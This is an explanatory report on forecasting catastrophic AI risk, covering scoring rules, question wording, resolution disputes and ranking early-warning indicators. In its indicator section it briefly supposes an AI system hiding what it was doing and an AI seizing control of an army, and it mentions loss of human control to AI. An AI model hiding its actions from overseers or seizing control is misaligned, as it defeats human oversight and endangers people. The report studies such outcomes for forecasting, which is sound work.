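# Forecasting AI and catastrophic risks when good proxy measures are hard to find

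## What forecasting platforms do, and why catastrophic-risk questions strain them

A forecasting platform is a website or programme that collects probability forecasts on stated questions and scores them once the outcomes are known. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are well-known examples. Most of their questions concern the near future, such as an election, an interest rate or the number of Americans claiming unemployment benefit in July. People who worry about catastrophic risk want to know how likely it is that advanced AI, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war will kill a large share of humanity this century, and they need an answer while there is still time to act. These questions are much harder because the outcome becomes known late or never, and few things measurable in the meantime track it closely.

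People rely on forecasts about such risks whether or not anyone writes them down. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made this point in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He observed that speakers at congressional hearings on AI assume the risk is large enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. When probabilities are published, a critic can at least say "mine is far lower" and explain why. Karger also warned that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", which applies to nearly every figure in this field.

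### The life of a forecasting question

Metaculus' *FAQ* gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a badly worded question, and a question about the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050 as a better one. People who disagree about everything else could look up that score and agree on it. The question's writer also sets resolution criteria, the rules for deciding how the question came out, in advance.

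Once the question opens, forecasters can enter probabilities and revise them as often as they like until it closes. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at first so that the earliest entries don't anchor everyone else, then shows a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts.

Next, somebody has to resolve the question by ruling on what happened. On Metaculus, only administrators can do this. Besides Yes and No, they can resolve a question as "Annulled" or "Ambiguous". "Annulled" means that the facts are clear but the question was faulty, as with one about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a word that research groups define differently. "Ambiguous" means that nobody can establish the facts. In 2022, Metaculus asked whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of the year. Some probably had in February, but no evidence settled the number. Metaculus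 could not leave the question open, because from then on it could only resolve as Yes or Ambiguous, and anyone who saw this would have forecast Yes with great confidence. Questions about extinction have the same defect in reverse, which favors forecasts of No.

If the question resolves properly, each forecaster gets a score. Metaculus averages that score over the whole time the question was open, so a forecaster who moves to 99% on the last afternoon gains very little.

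### Calibration and scoring rules

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Judging this takes many forecasts, and calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Platforms therefore also use a scoring rule, a formula that turns a probability and an outcome into a number. Write *f* for the forecast probability, and *o* for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The two common rules, as *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) sets them out (with the sign of the second reversed here, to match Metaculus), are:

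Brier score = (*f* − *o*)²

Logarithmic score = ln(*f*) if the event happens, ln(1 − *f*) if it doesn't

A Brier score runs from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), and a logarithmic score runs from 0 (perfect) down to minus infinity. Brier scores from different sources are not always on the same scale. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) uses a version that runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the errors on "happens" and "doesn't happen". *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from scoringrules, explains this doubling.

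Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Not every sensible-looking formula has this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* tries out a rule that simply awards the probability a forecaster gave to the correct outcome. On whether a fair die will show a six, an honest 17% earns 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% earns 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. Under a proper rule exaggeration loses. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event is 80% likely:

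| Probability reported | Brier if it happens | Brier if it doesn't | Expected Brier (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.17 | −0.53 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 | −0.50 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.17 | −0.54 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −∞ |

The two rules differ most on probabilities near 0% or 100%, where forecasts of catastrophic risks tend to fall. If a forecaster assigns 0% to an event that then happens, the Brier rule gives them the maximum penalty, but they can recover over later questions. The logarithmic rule gives them an infinite penalty, so they can never recover. Metaculus avoids infinite penalties by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. As a result, a forecaster who puts the chance of some disaster at one in 100,000 cannot enter that figure.

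### Markets, polls and panels

The price in a prediction market serves as a probability forecast. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 30 cents, the market's forecast is roughly 30%. The big real-money venues are Kalshi and Polymarket. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that 2026 was the year the business went from obscure hobby to multi-billion-dollar industry. Much of the growth has little to do with public policy. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which compares the two venues, counts 43.2 million sports trades on Kalshi, more than in any other subject. The legal position in the United States is unsettled. By June, the federal derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, had sued nine states to stop them regulating these markets (CBS News, *Some states want to regulate prediction markets. Should the feds let them?*).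 In November, it and the Justice Department sued Arkansas and Louisiana (ReadWrite, *CFTC and Justice Department sue Arkansas and Louisiana over event-contract crackdowns*, 2026).

In a prediction poll, people state probabilities instead of trading. The organiser scores their forecasts with a proper scoring rule and combines them statistically. Metaculus works this way. It was founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, and is now a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose in its charter. Its autumn tournament offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026) and adds new topical questions each week. Good Judgment Open also runs polls and compares each person's Brier score with the crowd's, according to the overview *Scoring Rules*.

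An expert panel is a closed group whose organiser picks the members and usually asks them for reasons as well as numbers. The largest on existential risk was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that it had 169 participants. Some were domain experts, with professional knowledge of a risk. The others were superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy records on short-run questions in earlier tournaments.

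Forecasting platforms do well on ordinary questions. *The knowability of the future*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, covers about one million resolved contracts on four platforms, in twelve domains and over horizons from hours to years, and reports that prices were highly calibrated overall. EconoTimes' coverage, *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), notes systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Blizovsky (2026), in the Hebrew-language *Research from Tel Aviv University*, identifies these areas, reporting that the platforms overestimate the chance of events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimate it in elections. Military conflict and technology are about the closest these platforms come to catastrophic risk. The sample also consists entirely of questions that could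 be resolved, within years at most, so good calibration on them is weak evidence about a forecast for 2100.

### What goes wrong with a catastrophe

Take the question "Will AI cause human extinction by 2100?" and put it through the same steps.

Wording these questions is already difficult, even though "extinction" is the clearest word available. Nuño Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, lists such problems in Sempere (2023), *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI". "Existential risk" can mean extinction or the loss of much of humanity's potential, and the second meaning requires a definition of potential. Even computing power per dollar is hard to define. The count depends on the numerical precision of the operations, and the spending may be circular,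 as when an AI company raises a billion dollars from its chip and cloud suppliers and then spends it on equipment from them.

The long wait for answers is another problem, because people get good at forecasting by predicting, checking and adjusting, and nobody completes many rounds of that on questions that take 75 years. Short-run practice may even teach the wrong habits. A forecaster who has learned from month-ahead questions that things change more slowly than expected could be badly wrong about 2060. The direct evidence on long-range skill is thin. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments first identified superforecasters, wrote in 2015 that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out beyond the obvious. Against this, Sempere cites later work by Tetlock in which experts forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead reached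 a Brier score of 0.07. Slow-moving variables rarely change, so such a low score may not show much skill. On the 0-to-1 scale, a person who answered 0% to everything would also score 0.07 if 7% of the events came true.

A question about human extinction can only be scored if the answer is No. If the answer is Yes, nobody is left to resolve the question or collect on a contract. A forecaster who cares about points should therefore say 0% from the first day, whatever they believe. Metaculus closed the Kyiv question because of the reverse problem, where Yes was the only answer left that could be scored. Less final outcomes also distort incentives. Sempere gives the example of a question on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. The prize for a correct Yes is worth almost nothing in a world where everyone is rich, so forecasters have a reason to lean towards No. A forecast can also make itself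 wrong if a high probability frightens people into reducing the risk. Asking for the probability "if nobody acts" avoids this in theory, but the question can't be resolved once somebody acts.

Finally, rarity makes track records unreliable. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a pandemic or some other large catastrophe. If Ann forecasts 2% every year and Bob forecasts 0%, Ann is exactly right, but in a year without a catastrophe Bob's Brier score is a perfect 0 and Ann's is 0.02², or 0.0004. The chance of ten such years in a row is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, and the chance of 34 in a row is still slightly above 50%, so Bob will probably have the better record for more than three decades.

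Sempere also claims that Ann will still have the worse record when the catastrophe comes, after 50 years on average, but she will probably have the better one. In the year of the event, Bob scores 1 and Ann scores 0.98², or about 0.96. That gap equals 99 of Ann's small annual losses, so she finishes ahead if fewer than 99 quiet years came before, which has a probability of about 86%. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob's score drops to minus infinity when the event happens.

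Ann can overtake Bob only if the disaster happens, and even then her lead may be small. If it strikes in year 50, the Brier totals are 0.98 for her and 1.00 for Bob, a difference that few readers of a leaderboard would notice. Years without a disaster are also weak evidence about the size of the risk, since 34 of them favour a true annual rate of 1% over 2% by a factor of only 1.4. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody survives to score the forecasts for that year, so Ann never overtakes Bob.

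### Rigour against relevance

Karger and colleagues describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Whether an AI system will reach some score on a software test next year is a rigorous question, since anyone can check the answer, but its relevance to extinction is open to doubt. A question about extinction itself is as relevant as possible, but rigorous resolution "may take decades". They list this trade-off as the first of ten challenges for any tournament on existential risk, and they don't think a single perfect question can remove it. They recommend a portfolio that combines questions that resolve cleanly but have uncertain relevance with questions that are clearly relevant but hard to resolve.

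They propose making rigorous questions more relevant by building clusters of early-warning indicators. Each indicator should correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with the others, so that it adds information. They illustrate this with a scenario in which rapid advances in AI badly disrupt white-collar employment by about 2040, and with three warning signs that experts had nominated in 2015. They also propose making relevant questions more rigorous by scoring forecasters on how well they predict the judgements of other skilled forecasters. This method, called reciprocal scoring, gives feedback in days.

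Neither half of the proposal is secure, as Karger and colleagues acknowledge. When they wrote, nobody knew how fast the link between an early indicator and a distant outcome fades. There is also no objective way to check that experts nominate good indicators, so selecting them brings back some of the subjectivity they were meant to remove. Agreement between skilled teams can reflect a shared mistake. The proposal is still plausible because its aims are modest. Karger and colleagues don't expect anyone to see decades ahead, but they argue that better foresight over one to five years would be worth having when so many lives are at stake. They expect the useful contributors to be people who revise short-range beliefs quickly.

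### The AI case

AI forecasting has all of these problems and some extra ones, which the rest of Sempere's list introduces well. One complaint is that AI questions have become less relevant to decisions. An early Metaculus tournament on AI progress asked how many language-processing preprints would appear by 2030 and what share of US output would come from software and information services. It is hard to name anyone who would act differently after learning the answers. Sempere would rather ask whether a particular safety research agenda will succeed, or whether a funder will renew its grants, but concedes that these may be worse by the usual standards for forecasting questions.

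Another problem is choosing the forecasters. Samotsvety expected AI to transform the world fairly soon, while the superforecasters in the XPT were more sceptical, though both groups had done well on short-run questions. Forecasters with good short-run records can evidently hold very different views of the long run, so the choice of panel partly determines the forecast.

Sempere also doubts that forecasters have considered the right hypothesis. Updating probabilities on evidence works only if the truth is among the possibilities the forecaster has considered. Most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had worked on AI risk for years, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. Some pessimists expect nothing unusual until the moment of disaster, so they have little to bet on beforehand. Sempere admits that forecasters can do little about this except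 point it out.

The remaining problems are more practical, and some have eased. Sempere complained in 2023 of patchy data on AI progress, scoring rules that discourage forecasters from sharing what they know, and a workforce of badly paid hobbyists who spend little time on each question. AI systems have since changed the supply of labour. In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus's contest between people and machines, its ten professional forecasters beat the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found statistically indistinguishable from zero. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A comparable forecast on an ordinary question is now far easier to get.

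AI progress is the exception. By Alexander's account, the best human and machine forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous million-dollar problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. Some experts dispute that this needs explaining. Still, we would expect this kind of error if forecasters had learned from short-run questions that things change slowly. Market prices, by contrast, overestimate technology in general, so applying a standard discount would not correct an AI forecast.

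Sempere still concludes that forecasting does tolerably well compared with alternatives such as books of abstract argument, think-tank reports, online debate and deference to prominent intellectuals. Scenario planning might be worse, since scenario planners can assume even more firmly that they know what shape future events will take.

### The order of work

Someone commissioning a forecast of this kind has to work in a certain order, because each choice limits the next. They start with the ultimate question, the distant one that matters, and word it so that different readers will understand it in the same way. They then look for proxies, or indicators, which are measurable, nearer events that might carry information about the ultimate question. Conditional trees, which are branching diagrams of such events, help to find and rank them. Before spending money on forecasting an indicator, they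 need to test whether it can stand in for the risk.

Once the questions are written, the commissioner can choose between a market, an open platform and a closed panel, and decide who should forecast. The commissioner then needs to decide how to score the forecasts, including those on questions whose outcomes will be known too late to use, and how to elicit and combine probabilities far below 1%. Where the indicators turn out to be weak, the commissioner has to rely more on a structured panel, with fixed rules for how experts and generalists give their estimates, argue and revise. Decision-makers then need the forecasts and an explanation of how far to trust them.

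## Writing a question about a vaguely defined risk

The question "Will AI cause a catastrophe?" is too vague to resolve. Its writer would have to choose an outcome, a threshold, a test of causation, a deadline, a source for the facts, and someone to judge the outcome if that source fails. Each choice makes the question easier to resolve but excludes some of the events people were worried about.

### Outcome and threshold

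Most question writers choose mass death as the outcome because deaths are countable. One death threshold comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the survey and also includes a question on a much smaller "harm event". Metaculus has a question about an outcome close to extinction. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compares it with similar questions on Manifold, a mostly play-money prediction market where users write their own questions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to define "existential catastrophe" itself.

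| What has to happen | Who uses it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Within five years, more than a tenth of everyone living at the outset dies | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | A pandemic that kills 300 million people |
| The human population falls below 5,000 | Metaculus | A permanent collapse to 50,000 survivors |
| Humanity dies out, or world output stays under $1 trillion a year or the population under 1 million, for a million years | Rosenberg and colleagues | AI systems ruling permanently over eight billion people |
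| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | The difference between one plane crash and extinction |

Even the 10% threshold is ambiguous unless the question specifies which deaths count. About 60 million people die in an ordinary year, so nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years without any catastrophe. If those deaths count, a disaster that kills another 6% or so is enough. A similar Metaculus question concerns a 10% fall in population, which also depends on births. At the usual rate of roughly 130 million births a year, about 18% of today's population would have to die before the total fell by 10%. Births would probably drop in a disaster of that size, which would lower that figure. The writer should state whether the threshold refers to all deaths, excess deaths or net population change.

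The figure of 5,000 has some basis in biology. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* cites a review of published estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself in the wild, with a median across species of 4,169. The million-year definition is closer to what philosophers mean by an existential catastrophe. It can help people state their beliefs, but no platform could score them on it because nobody could ever check the outcome. Even a question about plain extinction needs a deadline, because humanity will die out eventually, if only because of the heat death of the universe, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

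LEAP's harm event is far more likely to resolve as Yes (the median expert gave it 62% by 2050), so it can produce a score. Like many such questions, it combines deaths with money, which implies an exchange rate between them. LEAP's thresholds treat one death as equal to $2 billion. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* sets the rate at $10 million a death. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the thresholds for catastrophic harm include 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which works out at $100,000 a death. Under LEAP's thresholds, the number of deaths will usually determine how the question resolves, whereas under MIT's a financial disaster could count as a catastrophe without killing anyone. The writer also has to define what counts as a loss. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous, technology shares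 lost about $1 trillion in value, and a commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether that would count.

None of the definitions in the table covers a loss of human control without mass death. MIT's definition comes closest, since it includes "civilization-scale intangible harms" such as the collapse of democratic norms, but two honest judges could disagree about whether norms had collapsed. Rosenberg and colleagues asked separately when, if ever, AI would become "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" and be at least as dominant over humans as humans were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among participants worried about AI and 2450 among the sceptics. Some participants might welcome this outcome, so it can't simply be counted as a catastrophe.

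The choice of outcome can also change how far apart people seem to be. The same two groups gave median probabilities of 20% and 0.12% for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and very low human well-being, the medians were 40% and 30%. The second question changed both the outcomes and the time span, so we can't tell which mattered more, but a commissioner who had seen only the first pair of numbers would have misunderstood the disagreement.

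### What counts as "caused by AI"

Suppose a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen that kills a million people. Whether AI caused those deaths depends on the question:

- On Metaculus' population question, it probably did. The test is whether the event would have been extremely unlikely without substantial AI involvement in the previous year.
- On Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*, it didn't. The AI has to behave unexpectedly, and harm that a person ordered doesn't count.
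- On Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI*, it probably didn't. The AI has to be the primary cause, roughly in the sense of legal or moral fault. A collapsed bridge counts if an AI designed it and no human reviewed the design.
- On the $1 billion question, it depends on the chatbot's role. An AI that a human told to cause a disaster and left to work out the details counts, but a mere research assistant doesn't. Manifold shows that the question's creator added this clarification after trading had begun.

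Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* resolves as Yes if an official report or a major news organisation attributes the deaths to AI. This is easy to check, but it makes the forecast partly about how investigators and journalists assign blame.

These tests will also give different results as AI spreads. Once hospitals, power grids and armies all depend on AI, few disasters would have happened in the same way without it, so a "but for" test will count almost all of them. A "primary cause" test could count very few, because a human will usually have approved some step. A question writer can limit the problem by asking about misuse and malfunction separately.

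### Four ways of handling vagueness

A question writer can replace a vague idea with a single exact criterion. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a war between China and Taiwan. Instead of defining "war", the writer can ask whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Different people could agree on the answer, but the question would resolve as No if there were a naval blockade without that missile fire.

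Asking several overlapping questions shows how much forecasts depend on the definition. The XPT and its follow-up survey contained several versions of "When will we have very powerful AI?", and Hadshar (2023), *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, compares the superforecasters' answers. Their median date for a system that could pass four specified tests was 2060. Yet they gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly, and 3.8% to AI that made the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year. The last two figures come from the follow-up survey, which had more respondents and no reward for accuracy, so some of the gap may not be due to wording. Publishing just one of these numbers as "the superforecasters' view of AI timelines" would still have misled people badly.

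Overlapping questions split forecasters' attention. At one point Manifold traders gave a 56% chance to an AI disaster killing at least 10,000 people and 55% to one killing at least 1,000. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. Each market had fewer than 15 traders. A composite index would combine the questions into one number, but choosing the weights requires another judgement.

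A writer can also word the question loosely on purpose and rely on common sense to resolve it. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) required only that an attack use large language models "in some important way" before 2025. It resolved as No, with the crowd forecast at 0.4%. If a major attack had begun with phishing emails written by a chatbot, forecasters could have disagreed about whether the chatbot's role was "important". Loose wording suits outcomes that are likely to be obvious either way, and it can cover events that nobody thought to list.

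The remaining option is to name a judge. In the XPT, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. According to Hadshar, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them. A judge can consider evidence that no question writer in 2022 could have foreseen. But forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's opinions as well as the technology. Bostrom was also born in 1973, so a question that runs to 2100 needs someone to replace him as judge.

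*AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, instead relies on a "resolution council", a group that would give its best estimate where no official figure exists. For example, the council could estimate what share of US patents cover designs produced mainly by AI. The list also includes a question about how much extinction risk comes from the first training run ten times the size of GPT-4's. A council could not usefully settle that question, because a council helps only if new evidence emerges after the forecasts are made, and on this risk it might know no more than the forecasters.

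Judges' mistakes matter most when the event is rare. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening. The judge recognises it 95% of the time, and wrongly declares it 2% of the time when it hasn't happened. The chance of a Yes ruling is then

0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 2.9%

and about two thirds of that comes from false alarms. A forecaster who believes the risk is 1% should enter 3%. Extinction would be hard to declare by mistake, but "AI caused at least 50 deaths" would not. For such questions it is safer to use the judge only when the published sources fail.

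LEAP sometimes resolves a question by a later vote of its own panel, which has caused confusion. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the Institute's report had presented forecasts of such a vote as the probability of rapid AI progress. The Institute corrected the text. The question was three and a half pages long, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

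### A near miss in June 2026

LEAP's ninth survey, which closed on 10 June 2026, included a question on whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median forecast was 50% by 2030. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the controls on 30 June (Global Trade Alert, *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic’s Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

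The directive came from one of the named governments and clearly restricted the models. Whether it did so on "safety grounds" is more arguable. The letter cited national security without giving details, though Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), so a resolver would have had to rely on the company's account and on Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), in which a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

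The Institute did not have to settle any of this. It ruled that the directive did not count because the question was about restricting a release, and the directive arrived three days after the release.

That was the right ruling. Some LEAP participants had argued for a late date because governments tend to regulate the use of a product rather than its release. Counting the directive would have penalised them for reading the question carefully. But the lack of a Yes would mislead a commissioner who wanted to know whether a government would take a leading model off the market. Wording such as "prevent, delay or suspend public access" would have covered both cases. Once forecasts are in, the fair remedy is to leave the original question alone and add a second one with the wider wording.

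Writers can look for such gaps in advance by testing their criteria on past events. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) did this with rules for deciding which AI incidents to escalate. They tested eight criteria on ten incidents and identified design patterns that made the rules miss cases they were meant to catch.

### Annulled questions and automatic writing

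Bosse and colleagues say Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. They don't give a rate for disputes, which would include arguments over questions that were resolved. Their own work at the forecasting company FutureSearch shows in more detail why questions fail.

Their system writes and resolves questions automatically. It started from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. AI agents with web access drafted up to seven rough questions from each text, then added definitions, dates and sources. Other agents graded the 14,073 resulting questions and kept only those with top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution. Removing duplicates left 1,499, about one in nine. All were due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025. Three agents then looked up each answer, and if they disagreed, the system used another agent running on a different model.

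An expert forecaster checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors: two wrong answers and two answers to questions that the system should have annulled. From this, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly (95% interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of its questions need annulling (1.1% to 8.4%). They conclude that it writes clearer questions than Metaculus, but Metaculus's annulment rate of 8% lies inside the second interval. Their questions also ran for only a few months, which leaves less time for things to go wrong.

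All three questions that needed annulling failed because data was missing. A government shutdown stopped one source from collecting figures, and the sources for the other two never published what the question required. Question writers tend to worry about definitions, but they should also check that the source publishes the number they need. The system annulled only five questions in the full set, although a rate of 3.9% implies that about 58 needed it.

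The agents struggled most when a No answer depended on showing that something obscure had not happened, such as an addition to a sanctions list. Some treated a web search that found nothing as proof that it hadn't. Questions about AI governance often have this form, since a government could order a company to hold back a model without telling anyone. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes than the late-2025 models these agents ran on, but they still can't find unpublished records.

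The system is also unsuited to questions about catastrophes themselves, because its instructions favour questions that resolve within months and whose sensible forecasts fall between 5% and 95%. It could be useful for writing many questions about nearer events.

### A checklist and a rewritten question

- Write down the worry in plain words, then list the versions of it that would resolve as No.
- Give exact thresholds ("at least" or "more than") and say which deaths and losses count.
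- Try the causation test on misuse, on malfunction and on an AI that only helped.
- Set start and end dates with a time zone, and allow time afterwards for data to appear.
- Choose a source that publishes regularly, and check that it contains the figure.
- Name a fallback judge and a substitute, neither of whom may forecast on the question.
- Show the draft to a few readers and ask them what they think it means.
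- Don't change the criteria after forecasting opens.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025) is a draft that fails most of these tests. It covers the next ten years but has no resolution criteria, only a link to a news story. Forecasting was due to close after a month, so nobody could have updated on later evidence. A usable version might read:

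> Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2036 (UTC), will an event caused by AI kill at least one million people? The event must cause at least one million excess deaths between these dates and within 12 months of its start. AI caused the event if the deaths would have been very unlikely without the decisions, actions or output of an AI system in the year before the event began. Deliberate misuse counts. The World Health Organization's estimate determines the number of deaths, and an official inquiry by a government or a United Nations body determines the cause. If either is missing on 31 December 2038, or if inquiries reach different conclusions, three named judges decide by majority vote. Each has a named substitute, and none may forecast on the question. If the judges cannot establish the facts, the question resolves as Ambiguous. Forecasting stays open until 31 December 2036, or until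 the question resolves.

The threshold of one million matches MIT's, so readers can compare the answers. The new wording still excludes a loss of control that doesn't cause mass death. A companion question could be whether the same judges will agree, on the closing date, that AI has replaced humans as the main force shaping the future.

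## Finding near-term indicators and ranking them

The rewritten question above won't resolve until the end of 2036, and most commissioners will want to learn something sooner. They need indicators whose outcomes would change the probability people give to the ultimate question. Arithmetic shows that some of the most dramatic events that sound like good indicators are nearly useless.

### How far an answer should move a forecast

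For an indicator question to be informative, both answers must be reasonably likely, because forecasters don't learn much from an answer they were already sure of. The two answers must also imply clearly different probabilities for the ultimate question.

Write *p* for the chance that the indicator happens, *a* for the probability of the ultimate outcome if it does, and *b* for that probability if it doesn't. The forecaster's present estimate, the prior, has to be the weighted average of the two branches:

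prior = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

The expected shift is the average distance the estimate will move once the answer is known:

expected shift = *p* × |*a* − prior| + (1 − *p*) × |*b* − prior|

This simplifies to 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) × |*a* − *b*|. The product *p* × (1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is 50% and falls towards zero as the answer becomes certain.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 4.4% (an invented figure) and can follow one of two indicators. The first might be that a leading developer shuts down a system that had hidden what it was doing, and the second might be that an AI system takes control of a country's army.

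| | Indicator 1 | Indicator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it happens | 20% | 0.1% |
| Catastrophe forecast if it happens | 10% | 90% |
| Catastrophe forecast if it doesn't | 3% | 4.3% |
| Expected shift | 2.2 percentage points | 0.17 percentage points |

Indicator 2's expected shift is about 13 times smaller, even though it sounds far more decisive. In 999 cases out of 1,000, the forecaster learns only that an unlikely event did not happen.

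Karger and colleagues make the same point about nuclear war. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise the risk of extinction, but they put its chance below 0.001%. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people are much more likely, at perhaps 1% to 10%, but would barely change anyone's estimate of that risk. Question writers should look for events between these extremes.

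The formula gives the size of the shift but not its direction, because a consistent forecaster can't predict the direction. Someone who expects the next few indicators to raise their estimate should raise it now. An indicator can be evidence about the ultimate outcome without causing it, so a government needs separate forecasts to estimate what a policy would achieve.

### Two ways to score an indicator

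Karger and colleagues propose comparing indicators by their Evidence Ratio. A panel of superforecasters estimates the probability of a later event X, first supposing that the indicator happens and then supposing that it doesn't. The ratio is

Evidence Ratio = |mean if it happens − mean if it doesn't| ÷ (ε + average of the two standard deviations)

The standard deviations measure how much panel members disagree within each branch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high ratio means the branches are far apart and panel members agree on what each one implies.

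They illustrate this with two invented trees. The first question in one tree is whether AI will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. The next questions are about explosive economic growth by 2045 and existential catastrophe by 2070. The tree's branches give a 13.4% chance of catastrophe if AI passes the programming test and 1.4% if it doesn't. The first question in the other tree is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series. The chance of catastrophe is about 9% either way, so the ratio is zero.

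The Evidence Ratio has no term for *p*, so it can favour very unlikely events. In the table above, the branches are 7 points apart for Indicator 1 and about 86 points apart for Indicator 2. Suppose the panel's standard deviation is 2 points on every branch except the one where Indicator 2 happens, where it is 30. The ratios are then 3.5 and 5.4, so Indicator 2 ranks higher even though it is nearly useless. A commissioner should discard very unlikely events before comparing ratios. The panel should also include people who disagree, since a like-minded panel produces a high ratio even for a poor indicator.

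McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, use a measure that does include *p*. They define value of information as the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from learning the indicator's outcome:

value of information = *p* × KL(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × KL(*b*)

KL(*x*) = *x* ln(*x* / prior) + (1 − *x*) ln((1 − *x*) / (1 − prior))

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it measures how much a forecaster's new estimate differs from the old one.

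Someone who gives the ultimate question a probability of one in a million has little uncertainty to remove, so their raw scores will always be tiny. McCaslin and colleagues therefore divide each raw score by the score for learning the answer to the ultimate question. The resulting percentage of the maximum can be read as the share of a person's uncertainty that the indicator is expected to remove.

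By this measure, Indicator 1 scores 4.2% and Indicator 2 scores 1.4%. Indicator 1, the common-sense choice, still ranks higher, but by a factor of three instead of 13, because the logarithmic measure gives more weight to rare, very large jumps. This weighting affects the study's results.

### From interviews to 75 questions

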